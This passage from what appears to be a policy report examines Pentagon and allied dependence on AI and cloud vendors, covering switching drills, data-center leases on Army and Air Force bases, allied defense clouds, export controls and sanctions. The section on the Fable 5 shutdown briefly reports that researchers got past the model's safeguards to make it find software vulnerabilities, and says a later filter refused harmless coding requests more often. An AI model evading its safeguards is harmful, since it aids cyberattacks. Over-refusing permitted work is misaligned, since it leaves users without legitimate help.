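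Bright and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that the Pentagon can become independent of particular vendors without making its missions less effective. One of their main examples is a series of military experiments in which the Pentagon's digital office connected data across different companies' systems. The experiments are evidence that the systems can exchange data while all of them are working, but a commander can't learn from them what would happen if one of the companies left.

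### What a second supplier costs

Much of the extra cost comes from duplicated work. An official has to accept the risk for each system on each cloud, so an agency with 50 systems needs 50 of these decisions with one provider, and 100 if every system has a backup with another. Both versions then need updates, security patches and people who understand them, and adding companies to a contract doesn't increase the number of experts. JEDI's planners raised this problem in 2018.

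A second provider also gives attackers another way in. In the earlier comparison of large providers and separate agencies, a good provider had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. If a mission keeps a full copy of its data with each of two such providers, the chance that at least one exposes it is almost 4% a year. Adding the second provider therefore makes an outage less likely but a leak more likely, which is a good trade for air defense, where an outage could be disastrous, but a bad one for a list of secret informants.

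Splitting purchases can weaken discounts as well. In June 2026 the Navy combined its orders into one for each of the four JWCC companies, partly to get larger volume discounts, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Navy’s Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*. Suppose a command needs computing with a list price of $100 million a year. If one provider would give 20% off the whole order, and two would each give 15% off half of it, using two adds $5 million to the annual bill.

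Competition could lower prices, as JEDI's critics argued, because a provider has to offer better terms to a customer that can leave. But the threat to leave has to be credible. Microsoft knows that NAVSEA expects to need at least three years to move, so NAVSEA can't get much of a discount by threatening to leave.

These costs make it unreasonable to give every system a second supplier. Only missions that can tolerate no more than a short outage need one, and for many of them a backup of the most urgent functions would be enough. A payroll office may be safe with one provider if it stores a recent copy of its data elsewhere and has another way to pay people for a month or two.

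### A switching drill

Practicing the loss of a supplier is the most reliable way to find out whether a mission could survive it. JWCC already includes a limited version of this, in which each company had to explain how it would move a customer's data to another system in Department of Defense scenarios ranging from 100 gigabytes to 100 exabytes. Some scenarios also include source code, containers and system settings. The Pentagon chose the sizes to get prices, not to match real systems. On a 100-gigabit-per-second link, moving 100 petabytes would take about three months, and 100 exabytes would take more than 250 years.

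These tests measure how well a provider can get data out. They don't require anyone to run the mission at the other end. A full drill would go further:

1. Commanders write down the longest outage the mission can tolerate and the least it has to do. For an intelligence system, that might be to answer 200 questions an hour, with accuracy close to normal.
2. Organizers choose a day without telling the team that runs the system. They set up a separate test environment that has no access to the supplier's accounts, encryption keys, software licenses or support staff. It also has no access to other companies' products that run on the supplier's cloud.
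3. The clock starts. The team restores the mission from copies stored elsewhere, on a substitute's machines at the real classification level.
4. The team runs recorded work from a busy day through the restored system. The live system keeps running throughout, so a failed drill doesn't harm an operation.
5. The clock stops once the restored system has met the minimum standard for 24 hours.
6. The team records how long each obstacle held it up, fixes the worst ones and repeats the drill the following year.

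The organizers can then compare the result with the mission's limit:

**independence ratio = longest tolerable outage ÷ measured recovery time**

A mission can replace its supplier in time if the outage it can tolerate, divided by the time it needs to recover, is 1 or more. Suppose a mission can tolerate three days and its first drill takes 12, for a ratio of 0.25. Seven of those days were spent waiting for a security approval, three rebuilding a proprietary database, and two moving and checking data. If officials approve the substitute in advance, recovery takes five days and the ratio rises to 0.6. If engineers also replace the database beforehand, recovery takes two days and the ratio rises to 1.5.

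In this example, negotiating lower transfer fees would not have helped. The command learns from the drill where to spend its money, which it can't learn from a list of contracts. Renting 1,000 accelerators for a week-long drill would cost about $500,000 at $3 an hour each, plus staff time. Owning the same number as a permanent backup would cost $14 million a year.

A drill's results can still be too optimistic. The substitute supplier may have free machines in peacetime but none in a war. JWCC providers must report to the Pentagon each month how many processor cores are in use and how many are free, so organizers could check whether the spare capacity is usually there. A single drill also involves only one mission, while a real withdrawal would affect all of a supplier's military customers at once, and they would compete for the same machines and experts. The Pentagon should therefore sometimes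 test several missions at the same time.

An agency with a large platform can start by trying to move one part of it. For example, NAVSEA could try to restore only its fleet readiness analysis on Amazon's cloud, which would show whether its most urgent work really needs 36 months to move.

It is easiest to begin with the model layer, because Maven's users already have both ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon could switch one of them off for a day in a training exercise, give its questions to the other, and compare the answers with ones that experienced analysts had prepared. It could then answer Warren's question about how it compares models from different companies.

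## Commercial data centers on military bases

The Army and the Air Force have started offering companies land on their bases for AI data centers. The companies would own and run the buildings and could sell most of the computing to other customers, so a location on a base would not by itself give the military control of the computing. A site on a base can provide guards, land and backup power. The armed forces get computing from it only if they negotiate for it, and so far only the Army seems to be doing so.

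### How an enhanced use lease works

Under an enhanced use lease, a private developer gets long-term use of land that a military service isn't using but wants to keep. In return, the developer pays cash or provides goods or services. The law that authorizes these leases, 10 U.S.C. 2667, normally limits them to five years and lets the government revoke them at any time. A developer that has to borrow billions of dollars will want both terms waived, and the secretary of the service can waive them for the sake of national defense or the public interest.

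President Trump turned this power toward data centers in Executive Order 14318 of July 23, 2025. He told the military to identify suitable sites on its bases and lease them to private developers, according to In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*. A lease then goes through these steps:

1. **The service chooses the land.** At Fort Bliss, the Army reduced the area on offer to 1,384 acres for cultural and environmental reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.
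2. **Companies bid.** The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025) gave them a month. It used thresholds from the executive order, so a project had to need more than 100 megawatts and cost at least $500 million.
3. **The service selects a developer and negotiates only with that company.** In the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), bidders had to accept the main lease terms in advance, but the Army could still push for more rent after choosing a winner.
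4. **The service reviews the environmental effects.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. The Air Force plans to complete this review before it signs any lease.
5. **The two sides sign the lease.** The Army has the land appraised, and the rent can't be lower than its fair market value. The developer can pay in cash, in kind or both.
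6. **The developer builds and runs the data center** at its own expense.
7. **The developer clears the site.** It has to restore the land to its earlier condition before the lease runs out.

The Army also required each project to be viable without Army money or commitments. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, but it means the developer's lenders will rely on rent from commercial customers, who will want firm contracts. The Army can't easily take those customers' machines later unless it reserves that right before they sign.

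### Three offers compared

| | Air Force, 2025 | Army at Fort Bliss and Dugway, 2026 | Army at nine bases, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Private developer | Carlyle at Fort Bliss, CyrusOne at Dugway | Private developer |
| Length of lease | Long-term | 50 years | 25 years, possibly longer |
| Power | First claim for the base in a grid outage, if the developer builds a power plant | Plans for at least 100 megawatts of generation on site | Power for the base within one hour of an outage, for at least 14 days |
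| Military right to computing | None, but the Air Force may buy some | A share, of undisclosed size | No announced share, but a preference for campuses built for Top Secret work |

The Air Force offered land for data centers at bases in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia. Its officials said the data centers would mainly serve commercial customers. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* states that the Air Force was neither requiring nor guaranteeing any use of its own. If an owner persuaded an Air Force office to become a customer, the two would negotiate a separate contract, and the office would be an ordinary tenant.

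The Army's aims seem to have changed during 2026. In January, its stated objective was the highest financial return from the land. By April, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) described the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects as an exchange of land for access to computing power.

The Army's November 2026 offer is mainly about electricity. Companies may propose a power plant alone or with a data center, but the Army will reject proposals for a data center alone. The offer is part of the Strategic Capital Initiative, which the Army began in February to bring private investment into military infrastructure (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The nine sites include Fort Bragg in North Carolina, Fort Hood in Texas and Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State. Bids are due on January 18, 2027.

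The Army's first choice for the data centers is hardened, physically isolated campuses that meet the standard for Top Secret work, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its next choice is very large sites for AI and other heavy computing.

The preference for Top Secret campuses is the most promising part of the three offers. Such a campus would already have the approved building and cleared staff that are hard to arrange in a crisis. But few customers outside the government would pay extra for that kind of building, so a developer has little reason to build one until an agency agrees to rent it. A land lease doesn't include that agreement.

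### Fort Bliss and Dugway

The U.S. Army announced its first two choices on March 26 in *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). It picked the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss, on the edge of El Paso, Texas. It picked CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds run by KKR and BlackRock, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in the Utah desert. The Army expects the Dugway data center to begin operating in fiscal 2029.

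David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, told reporters in April that the Army was aiming for about 100 megawatts of computing at Fort Bliss by the end of 2027. He said the data center complex would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029. The Texas Tribune pointed out that all the power plants of the local utility, El Paso Electric, can generate about 2.9 gigawatts.

The 2029 figure looks more like an ambition than a funded plan. If cooling and other overheads add 15% to the computers' power demand, 3 gigawatts would run about 2.6 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than three times what OpenAI's Abilene campus had in November 2026. At Abilene's prices, that would cost roughly $100 billion. The reported investment is about $2 billion at each base, according to a *Financial Times* story summarized in 李's *以土地换算力*.

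Even the first 100 megawatts would cost about $3.8 billion at Abilene's prices. The $2 billion may leave out the accelerators, which a tenant could buy for itself, as Oracle does in Abilene.

The Texas Tribune reported that Carlyle plans to use most of the capacity for its own business, while the military would have access to a more secure part of the data center. If the military got 10% of the first 100 megawatts, it could run about 12,000 accelerators. The command in the earlier examples needs 8,000 in wartime, so even this small share could meet its needs.

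If Carlyle provides only a guarded hall with power and cooling, the Army still has to buy accelerators or find a cloud provider to install them. Some of the money in the AI Arsenal request could have paid for that. The Army hasn't published enough about the deal to show whether it would get accelerators or only the space for them.

### Has Carlyle signed a lease?

Reports conflict on whether the Army has finalized leases for the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects. In a feature dated December 7, In These Times reported that the Army had leased the Fort Bliss land to Carlyle, and cited a reporter at Military.com who called both projects real deals. A Fox report of November 28, carried by the Michigan radio station WHMI, said the Army had not finalized either lease.

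The second account is probably right. It distinguishes between selecting a company and signing a lease, and the Army described the March selection as "not yet final". The sides could have signed a lease in the nine days between the two reports, but the Army doesn't appear to have announced one.

The Army has not signed a lease, so it can still bargain over how many machines it gets, who runs them and what happens in a crisis. Any change will cost the Army much more once Carlyle has borrowed money and promised capacity to customers. The target date is also getting close. xAI started Colossus 1 in an existing factory, but the Army and Carlyle are starting on undeveloped desert and still face an environmental review.

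### How much computing can the land buy?

If the Army takes its rent in computing, the amount depends on what the land is worth:

**accelerators the rent can buy = yearly rent ÷ yearly price of renting one accelerator**

At the earlier illustrative price of $3 an hour, one accelerator costs $26,280 a year. The Fort Bliss site covers 1,384 acres. The rents below are also illustrative.

| Rent per acre each year | Total yearly rent | Accelerators it buys |
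|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $6.9 million | About 260 |
| $19,000 | $26 million | About 1,000 |
| $152,000 | $210 million | About 8,000 |

Desert land is cheap, so the Army would get a few hundred accelerators if it charged close to an ordinary rent. To cover the example command's wartime needs, it would have to charge rent more typical of city land.

A developer might agree to pay far more than the appraised value if the base let it open sooner. A site with 100 megawatts of computing could hold about 120,000 accelerators. If customers rented all of them all the time at $3 an hour each, they would bring in around $3.2 billion a year. Opening three months earlier would be worth up to $800 million in revenue. Giving the Army 1,000 accelerators would cost the developer $26 million a year in lost rent, less than 1% of that annual revenue.

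Speed is therefore the Army's strongest bargaining point, if the Army can deliver it. A base has plenty of open land under one owner, and the executive order is meant to shorten federal permitting. But a developer building on private land in Texas may not need a federal environmental review. If the review at Fort Bliss runs late or ends up in court, Carlyle will have less reason to offer the Army good terms.

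The Army could also ask for payment in kind in the form of roads, repairs or new buildings, which would help the base but not improve its access to computing. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that payment in kind could leave local governments worse off, because they may have to provide more infrastructure for a site they can't fully tax.

### Fourteen days of backup power

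A data center on a base could help the military most directly by providing backup power. Bases usually buy electricity from the same grid as their civilian neighbors. A large data center needs its own dependable supply, and the military services want to use it too when the grid fails.

If a developer has built a power plant for its data center, the Air Force's 2025 terms give the base the first right to buy that power during an outage, at a price the two sides would negotiate separately. If the developer takes all its power from the grid, the base gains no backup power.

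The Army has strengthened the duty to supply bases with backup power over time. In June 2026 it asked for power plants, without data centers, at seven bases in the eastern United States. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026), the developer of each plant normally sells the electricity to outside customers but must supply the base for at least 14 days if an outage lasts more than four hours. The Army does not count this backup service as the main part of the rent, so the developer also owes something else.

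The November offer cut the four hours to one. Batteries or diesel generators would have to power hospitals, radars and command posts for that first hour.

A plant that met only the Army's 14-day minimum would cover most storms, but less than a sixth of the time the Pentagon now wants. New rules will require most US bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026).

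Reliable on-site power depends on the fuel supply as much as the plant. Army officials said gas turbines were the most likely source of power at Fort Bliss. A gas plant can run for months if its pipeline keeps supplying fuel, but the same disaster can disable both the pipeline and the grid. In February 2021, a deep freeze in Texas cut both gas production and power generation, and each shortage made the other worse. To ensure 14 days of power, a developer would need fuel stored on site or a second kind of generator.

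If a base draws power from the plant that supplies the data center, the data center may have less to run on. Suppose the data center uses 115 megawatts, the plant's full output. If the grid fails and the base needs 50 megawatts from the plant, only 65 are left, and the data center has to shut down 43% of its load. Unless the lease specifies the order in which halls are shut down, the developer could shut down the military's part first and keep its best-paying customer running.

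The simplest solution is a larger plant. In this example, a 165-megawatt plant would supply both the base and the data center. The lease should also guarantee power for the military's machines, because the Army's backup requirement protects the base, while the people who depend on those machines may be thousands of miles away.

### What a base site changes

Commercial data centers already have fences and guards, but a military base adds armed patrols and gate checks. US law also allows the military to stop drones over certain bases, while private owners may not shoot them down. This difference matters more since the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, argued that a base is a good place for the military's servers because the military has to protect them.

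A data center on military land may not get the base's full protection. Where it can, the Air Force plans to move the base fence so that the data center is outside it and workers don't have to pass through base security every day. This makes construction easier and keeps thousands of contractors off the base, but the site would rely mostly on the developer's guards. Where moving the fence isn't practical, workers must meet the base's security requirements, which are usually much less strict than the background investigation for a Secret clearance.

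At Fort Bliss, the Army chose land at the edge of the base, near homes and a highway. Army representatives told Representative Veronica Escobar (2026), a Democrat from El Paso, that they had not finished assessing how to protect the site against terrorism and other attacks. She called for a classified briefing on the threats. Acting on the findings would be much cheaper before the developer designs the buildings than afterward.

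Owning the land also gives the Army some influence over who owns the data center. The lease can give the Army the right to approve any buyer, which would have helped Australia's defense department when Chinese investors bought a stake in its Sydney landlord. The Army could also refuse to renew a lease after 25 or 50 years.

### What a base site leaves alone

The Army would own only one of the six layers of an AI service at Fort Bliss, the land, though it might have a claim on some of the power. Companies would own the rest. The Pentagon lost access to Claude, and Unit 8200 lost access to part of Microsoft's cloud, because of decisions about the top two layers. Housing the machines on a military base would not have changed either outcome.

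Eviction is a poor remedy when a tenant stops cooperating. If the Army had kept its right to revoke the lease, it could force the developer off the land, but it would be left with an empty building or a cleared site and no working computers. Commercial customers with no part in the dispute would also lose service.

A developer can also rent whole halls to a cloud provider or hire another company to run the site. The Army's missions would then depend on a company that had not signed the Army's contract with the developer. To fix this, the Army would have to require the developer to include the military's rights in every subcontract and lease.

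A commander at Fort Bliss who suddenly needed machines would have no higher priority for Carlyle's part of the data center than a commander in Hawaii. Without reserved capacity or an interruption clause, both would have to wait or ask for a rated order.

The lease negotiations are a good time to get such a clause, because Carlyle has no tenants at the site yet. The clause could, for example, give the Army 2% of the capacity permanently and the right to use another 10% for up to 90 days in a crisis. The Army would probably have to accept less cash or fewer services in return.

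Putting military and commercial machines on one base also concentrates risk. An enemy that attacked Fort Bliss to hurt the 1st Armored Division could also disable a large commercial AI site. A mission that relied on computing at Fort Bliss would still need a backup data center far away.

### Objections around the bases

In an August poll that Cook cites, about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area. Shortly before the Army made its November offer, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on building data centers on public land. Nieberg found that the Army was considering land within half a mile of homes and businesses at Fort Hood and of civilian housing at Fort Bragg.

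Escobar's May 21 letter to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll contains the most detailed objections to the Fort Bliss project. She asked why the Army had chosen a site beside residential neighborhoods when the base covers more land than Rhode Island. Army representatives had told her that sites farther inside the base could interfere with training and testing. She did not believe this ruled out all of them, and urged the Army and Carlyle to reconsider.

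Escobar also thought the schedule was too fast. The Army expected to begin the environmental review almost as soon as it signed preliminary terms with Carlyle, and to finish it by the end of 2026. But officials still said the water and power plans were too preliminary to discuss in detail. Her objection is reasonable, since nobody can properly assess the pollution from a power plant without knowing its size and fuel.

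Water is a particular worry in El Paso, where the Army rated the water risk as "extremely high" in its bidding documents. Most of the base's supply comes from its own wells in the Hueco Bolson, the aquifer that is also the city's main source. Fitzgerald promised that the data center would be "water neutral", meaning that it would replace as much water as it used. El Paso Water, the city's utility, had no details of how the data center could do that. A desalination plant that the utility owns jointly with the Army might help.

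The Army has since written stricter water rules for other bases. According to WHMI, developers responding to the November offer may not draw on local aquifers and must use sources such as treated wastewater or brackish groundwater for industrial processes. Fort Bliss isn't one of the nine bases, so its neighbors would have the same protection only if Carlyle's lease included it.

Residents also fear higher electricity bills and dirtier air. A power plant used only by the data center would protect the grid from the extra demand, but if it burned gas, people in El Paso would still breathe the exhaust. In April, the Army had not decided whether El Paso Electric or an independent company would build the plant, or whether it would connect to the grid. Udinmwen later reported in *Our data centers are not going to be just big buildings* that all the proposed sites must generate their own power.

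Local governments may collect some tax revenue from the project. They can't tax federal land, but 10 U.S.C. 2667 lets them tax a private tenant's interest in it. The Texas Tribune noted that the amount could depend on whether Carlyle or the Army ends up owning the buildings.

Ralph Carrasco, who lives near the site and has campaigned against it, told In These Times that the Army was putting a burden on civilians "without any real benefit" to them. Army officials responded to such complaints in April by promising that the project wouldn't affect local water or electricity bills. Fitzgerald said he was looking for common ground, but that the military needs these capabilities and has to "put them somewhere". This explains why the Army wants data centers, but not why most of a site it justifies by military need should serve Carlyle's customers.

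### The dispute in Congress

John Garamendi, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, tried to make the Pentagon answer that question before it signed a lease. Garamendi (2026), in *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, proposed that the defense secretary send Congress a certification at least 90 days before allowing a company to build or run a data center. It would have had to cover:

- which military programs would use the computing, how much would go to commercial customers, and whether the contract required any military use
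- how the base would keep operating if the data center caused a power failure
- the effects on water, energy costs, noise, light and training
- the risks from foreign hardware and software
- whether the military might reasonably need the land within the next 50 years

A data center would have needed the commander's written permission to use the base's emergency power. The Pentagon would also have had to report every year on how the military used each site and whether it was considering a "kick out" clause for data centers that harmed the base or its neighbors.

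A careful landlord would ask most of these questions anyway. But Garamendi also wanted the secretary to determine that a data center "poses no risk to national defense", which no official could honestly say about any large building full of imported electronics. It would have been more realistic to require the secretary to describe the risks and explain why they were acceptable.

The committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centers on June 4 and then approved the defense policy bill by 44 votes to 12, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). Garamendi's amendment was evidently among those rejected. Other members proposed further limits before the full House took up the bill. Representative Rashida Tlaib (2026) wanted to ban AI data centers on all federal land and remove existing ones. Scholten's milder proposal,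 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have required new data centers to use water-saving technology where possible.

Limits on Chinese equipment worried the Army more. A senior official told reporters on June 5 that two proposals in Congress could make the projects hard to build because American factories don't yet make some of the parts they need, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026). An Army official quoted in Federal News Network's *AI data centers* wanted Congress to encourage companies to "build on secure federal land" instead of driving them away.

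Later that month, House appropriators added language to the defense spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases, and approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Emil Michael objected to the restrictions under consideration in that bill. He argued that limits on technology from China, Russia and Iran would hurt the supply chain when production was already expensive, and could discourage companies from working with the military, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Congressional Restrictions Would Limit AI Development, Pentagon Claims* (2026).

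Michael and the Army have a fair point about parts. If Congress bans every Chinese component and no other supplier can deliver in time, developers will build the same data centers on private land, where the Pentagon has less say over what goes into them. Congress could instead ban Chinese parts that contain software or connect to a network, such as the controllers for batteries and cooling systems, and give developers a few years to replace simpler parts.

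Their argument doesn't apply to Garamendi's questions about who will use the computing. A developer can answer those without changing any parts, and the Army needs the answers to judge whether it is getting a good deal.

### Where the defense bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), to the full Senate in mid-June, and the House passed its own version on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions, but they did not mention data centers in their announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a House text from the same date.

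The House and Senate each released a version of the defense policy bill that day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, before any new rule on data centers in the bill takes effect. The House appropriators' language is in a separate spending bill, so it could fail even if the policy bill passes.

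Section 1531 of the fiscal 2026 defense policy act requires the defense secretary to ensure that plans for data centers on military bases consider energy and usage requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Considering a data center's power use doesn't entitle the military to any of its computing, so at Fort Bliss the Army would have to secure that access in its lease with Carlyle.

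## Allied governments that rent from American companies

If the US Army and Carlyle have a dispute over a data center, the Army's own government writes the laws that settle it. An allied military that rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft lacks that advantage and depends on both the company and the US government. The company might refuse to serve it, as Microsoft did with Israel's Unit 8200, and the US government can order the company to cut off a customer or hand over the customer's data. A contract can limit what the company chooses to do, but it cannot exempt the company from US law.

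Allies rent from American companies partly because they have few alternatives. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Allies also want systems that work with American ones. Australia and Britain gave closer cooperation with the United States as a reason for their largest defense cloud contracts.

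### Five defense clouds

Australia is buying from two American companies. Amazon is building a Top Secret cloud for Australia's defense and intelligence agencies, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. Amazon's local subsidiary will run the cloud from three data centers in secret locations and is due to begin operations by 2027 (Greene, 2024, *Amazon wins contract to store 'top secret' Australian military intelligence*). The Australian Department of Defence chose Google for work classified Secret, according to Defence Connect's *Australia marks major milestone in operational and intelligence data*.

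Germany, Britain and NATO have bought Google's air-gapped cloud, a set of servers and software that runs without any connection to Google. BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' computers, agreed in May 2025 to install two physically separate copies by the end of 2027. Britain's defense ministry signed a £400 million contract in September 2025. NATO's communications agency bought the system in November 2025 for an analysis and training center in Poland.

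| Customer and supplier | Who owns the building | Who runs the system | Air-gapped? | If updates stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Top Secret (Amazon) | Not announced | Amazon's Australian subsidiary | Probably, but not announced | Not announced |
| Australia, Secret (Google) | Not announced | Not announced | Yes | Should keep running for a time |
| Britain (Google) | Not announced | Not announced | Yes | Should keep running for a time |
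| Germany (Google) | BWI | BWI | Yes | Should keep running for a time |
| NATO (Google) | Not announced | Not announced | Yes | Should keep running for a time |

Germany appears to have the most control, because its own company has the building and the staff. Google could stop sending software but could not enter the building and switch off the machines. Amazon's Australian subsidiary has to obey Australian law, but the US government could pressure its American parent to give it orders.

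The air-gapped systems should keep running for a while because they don't need to contact their supplier, but known security holes would stay open and software certificates would expire. There appears to be no public estimate of how long any of the five systems could last. A customer could find out by running a test copy for six months without updates and recording what fails.

These governments have published few of the relevant contract terms. Christopher Rule, a manager at the Australian communications company GME, told Defence Connect he expected Google to have to guarantee Australia's control over its data. GME hopes to supply equipment for the system, and Rule's expectation doesn't establish that the contract includes such a guarantee.

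The strictest contract also covers only part of an agency's work. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency behind the Top Secret cloud, has a separate three-year contract for Amazon's ordinary public cloud, according to iTnews' *ASD signs $70 million AWS cloud contract*.

### Who runs the data centers outside the United States?

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how much of the world's computing US law could reach through American companies. In 2024 they searched for data center projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a total reported investment of $360 billion.

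Their main figures are for operators (companies that ran the site or provided cloud services there), not owners.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these were the expensive ones. They accounted for 75% of investment in projects with a known operator. Their share of all investment is uncertain because much of the money went to projects whose operator is unknown. It would be 48% if none of the unknown operators were American and 84% if all of them were.

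Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing US authorities might have a legal claim over. They took an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the rest:

**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76**

The 76% figure is less reliable than it appears. The industry estimate covers only very large data centers, while the 775 projects include small ones and national supercomputers. Investment is also a rough measure of computing power, because the costs of land, labor and chips vary by country. China publishes little about its data centers, so the sample probably misses many that no American company runs.

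The study also treats very different kinds of control alike. It lists both Equinix and Amazon as American operators, but Equinix mostly rents out space and power for other companies' servers, while Amazon runs the servers itself and can cut off a single customer.

Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the British, German and NATO contracts. Their figures are good evidence that data centers in a country's own territory are often under the influence of a foreign company, but they don't show how many military systems are under that influence.

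### How foreign users lost Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used its power over an American supplier, and allied governments had no warning. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defense.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

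The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It later tested several weaker models and said they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

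Buying Fable through another company's cloud did not protect customers from losing access. Amazon had been offering the model on its Bedrock service, where customers could keep their data in a chosen region (AWS (2026)). Woodward and Rogoyski note that those customers lost access at the same time as Anthropic's own, because the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the model. An ally with contracts for Fable on both Amazon's and Google's clouds would have lost it on both.

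British officials spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defense because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models.

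On June 26 the Commerce Department let a group of approved American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company restored its own services first and promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often.

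The shutdown probably did little direct military harm. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so defense ministries had little time to build around it, and customers could go back to an older Claude model. There is no public evidence that the shutdown interrupted an allied operation. An order covering every Claude model would have been much worse, since the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude.

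Allied politicians treated the episode as a warning. Tom's Hardware reports that figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands described access to leading models as critical infrastructure. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis argues that the order may have reflected a real security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support him, since Americans lost access too. But defense planners have to prepare for an outage whatever the motive, and the US government had published no criteria that would help allies predict the next one.

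### Export controls

An export control is a rule that requires a government license to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Commerce Department used a quick version called an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a license. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The law probably does not cover someone who only uses a model over the internet. The model's weights never leave the company's servers, and the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada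 sued to overturn the order.

An order can take effect even when the government's authority to issue it is doubtful. Anthropic obeyed within hours, though it disagreed with the order, and any court ruling would have come much later. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend their services, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Such a lawsuit could help an ally get its service back, but it would not prevent the outage unless a judge acted immediately.

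Export controls apply more clearly to an air-gapped system in an allied country, because its supplier has to send software and equipment across a border. The US government could block new versions of the model, security updates and replacement accelerators. The installed copy would keep working. Under the June order, however, an ally might have needed a license to pass its copy of Fable to another agency in the same country.

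Allies may also have to wait longer for new models even without an order. Mayer Brown notes that in the same month, at the government's request, another American developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

### Sanctions

Sanctions bar American companies from dealing with a named person, organization or country. The president can usually impose them by declaring an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Because sanctions apply to the customer rather than to a product, they can end every service at once, from email to AI accelerators.

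In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

Membership in an alliance doesn't rule out sanctions. In December 2020 the United States sanctioned the defense procurement agency of Turkey, a NATO member, for buying a Russian air-defense system, and stopped granting the agency export licenses. Sanctions against Britain or Australia are hard to imagine, but a defense cloud contract can last a decade or more, and relations could change in that time.

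### The CLOUD Act

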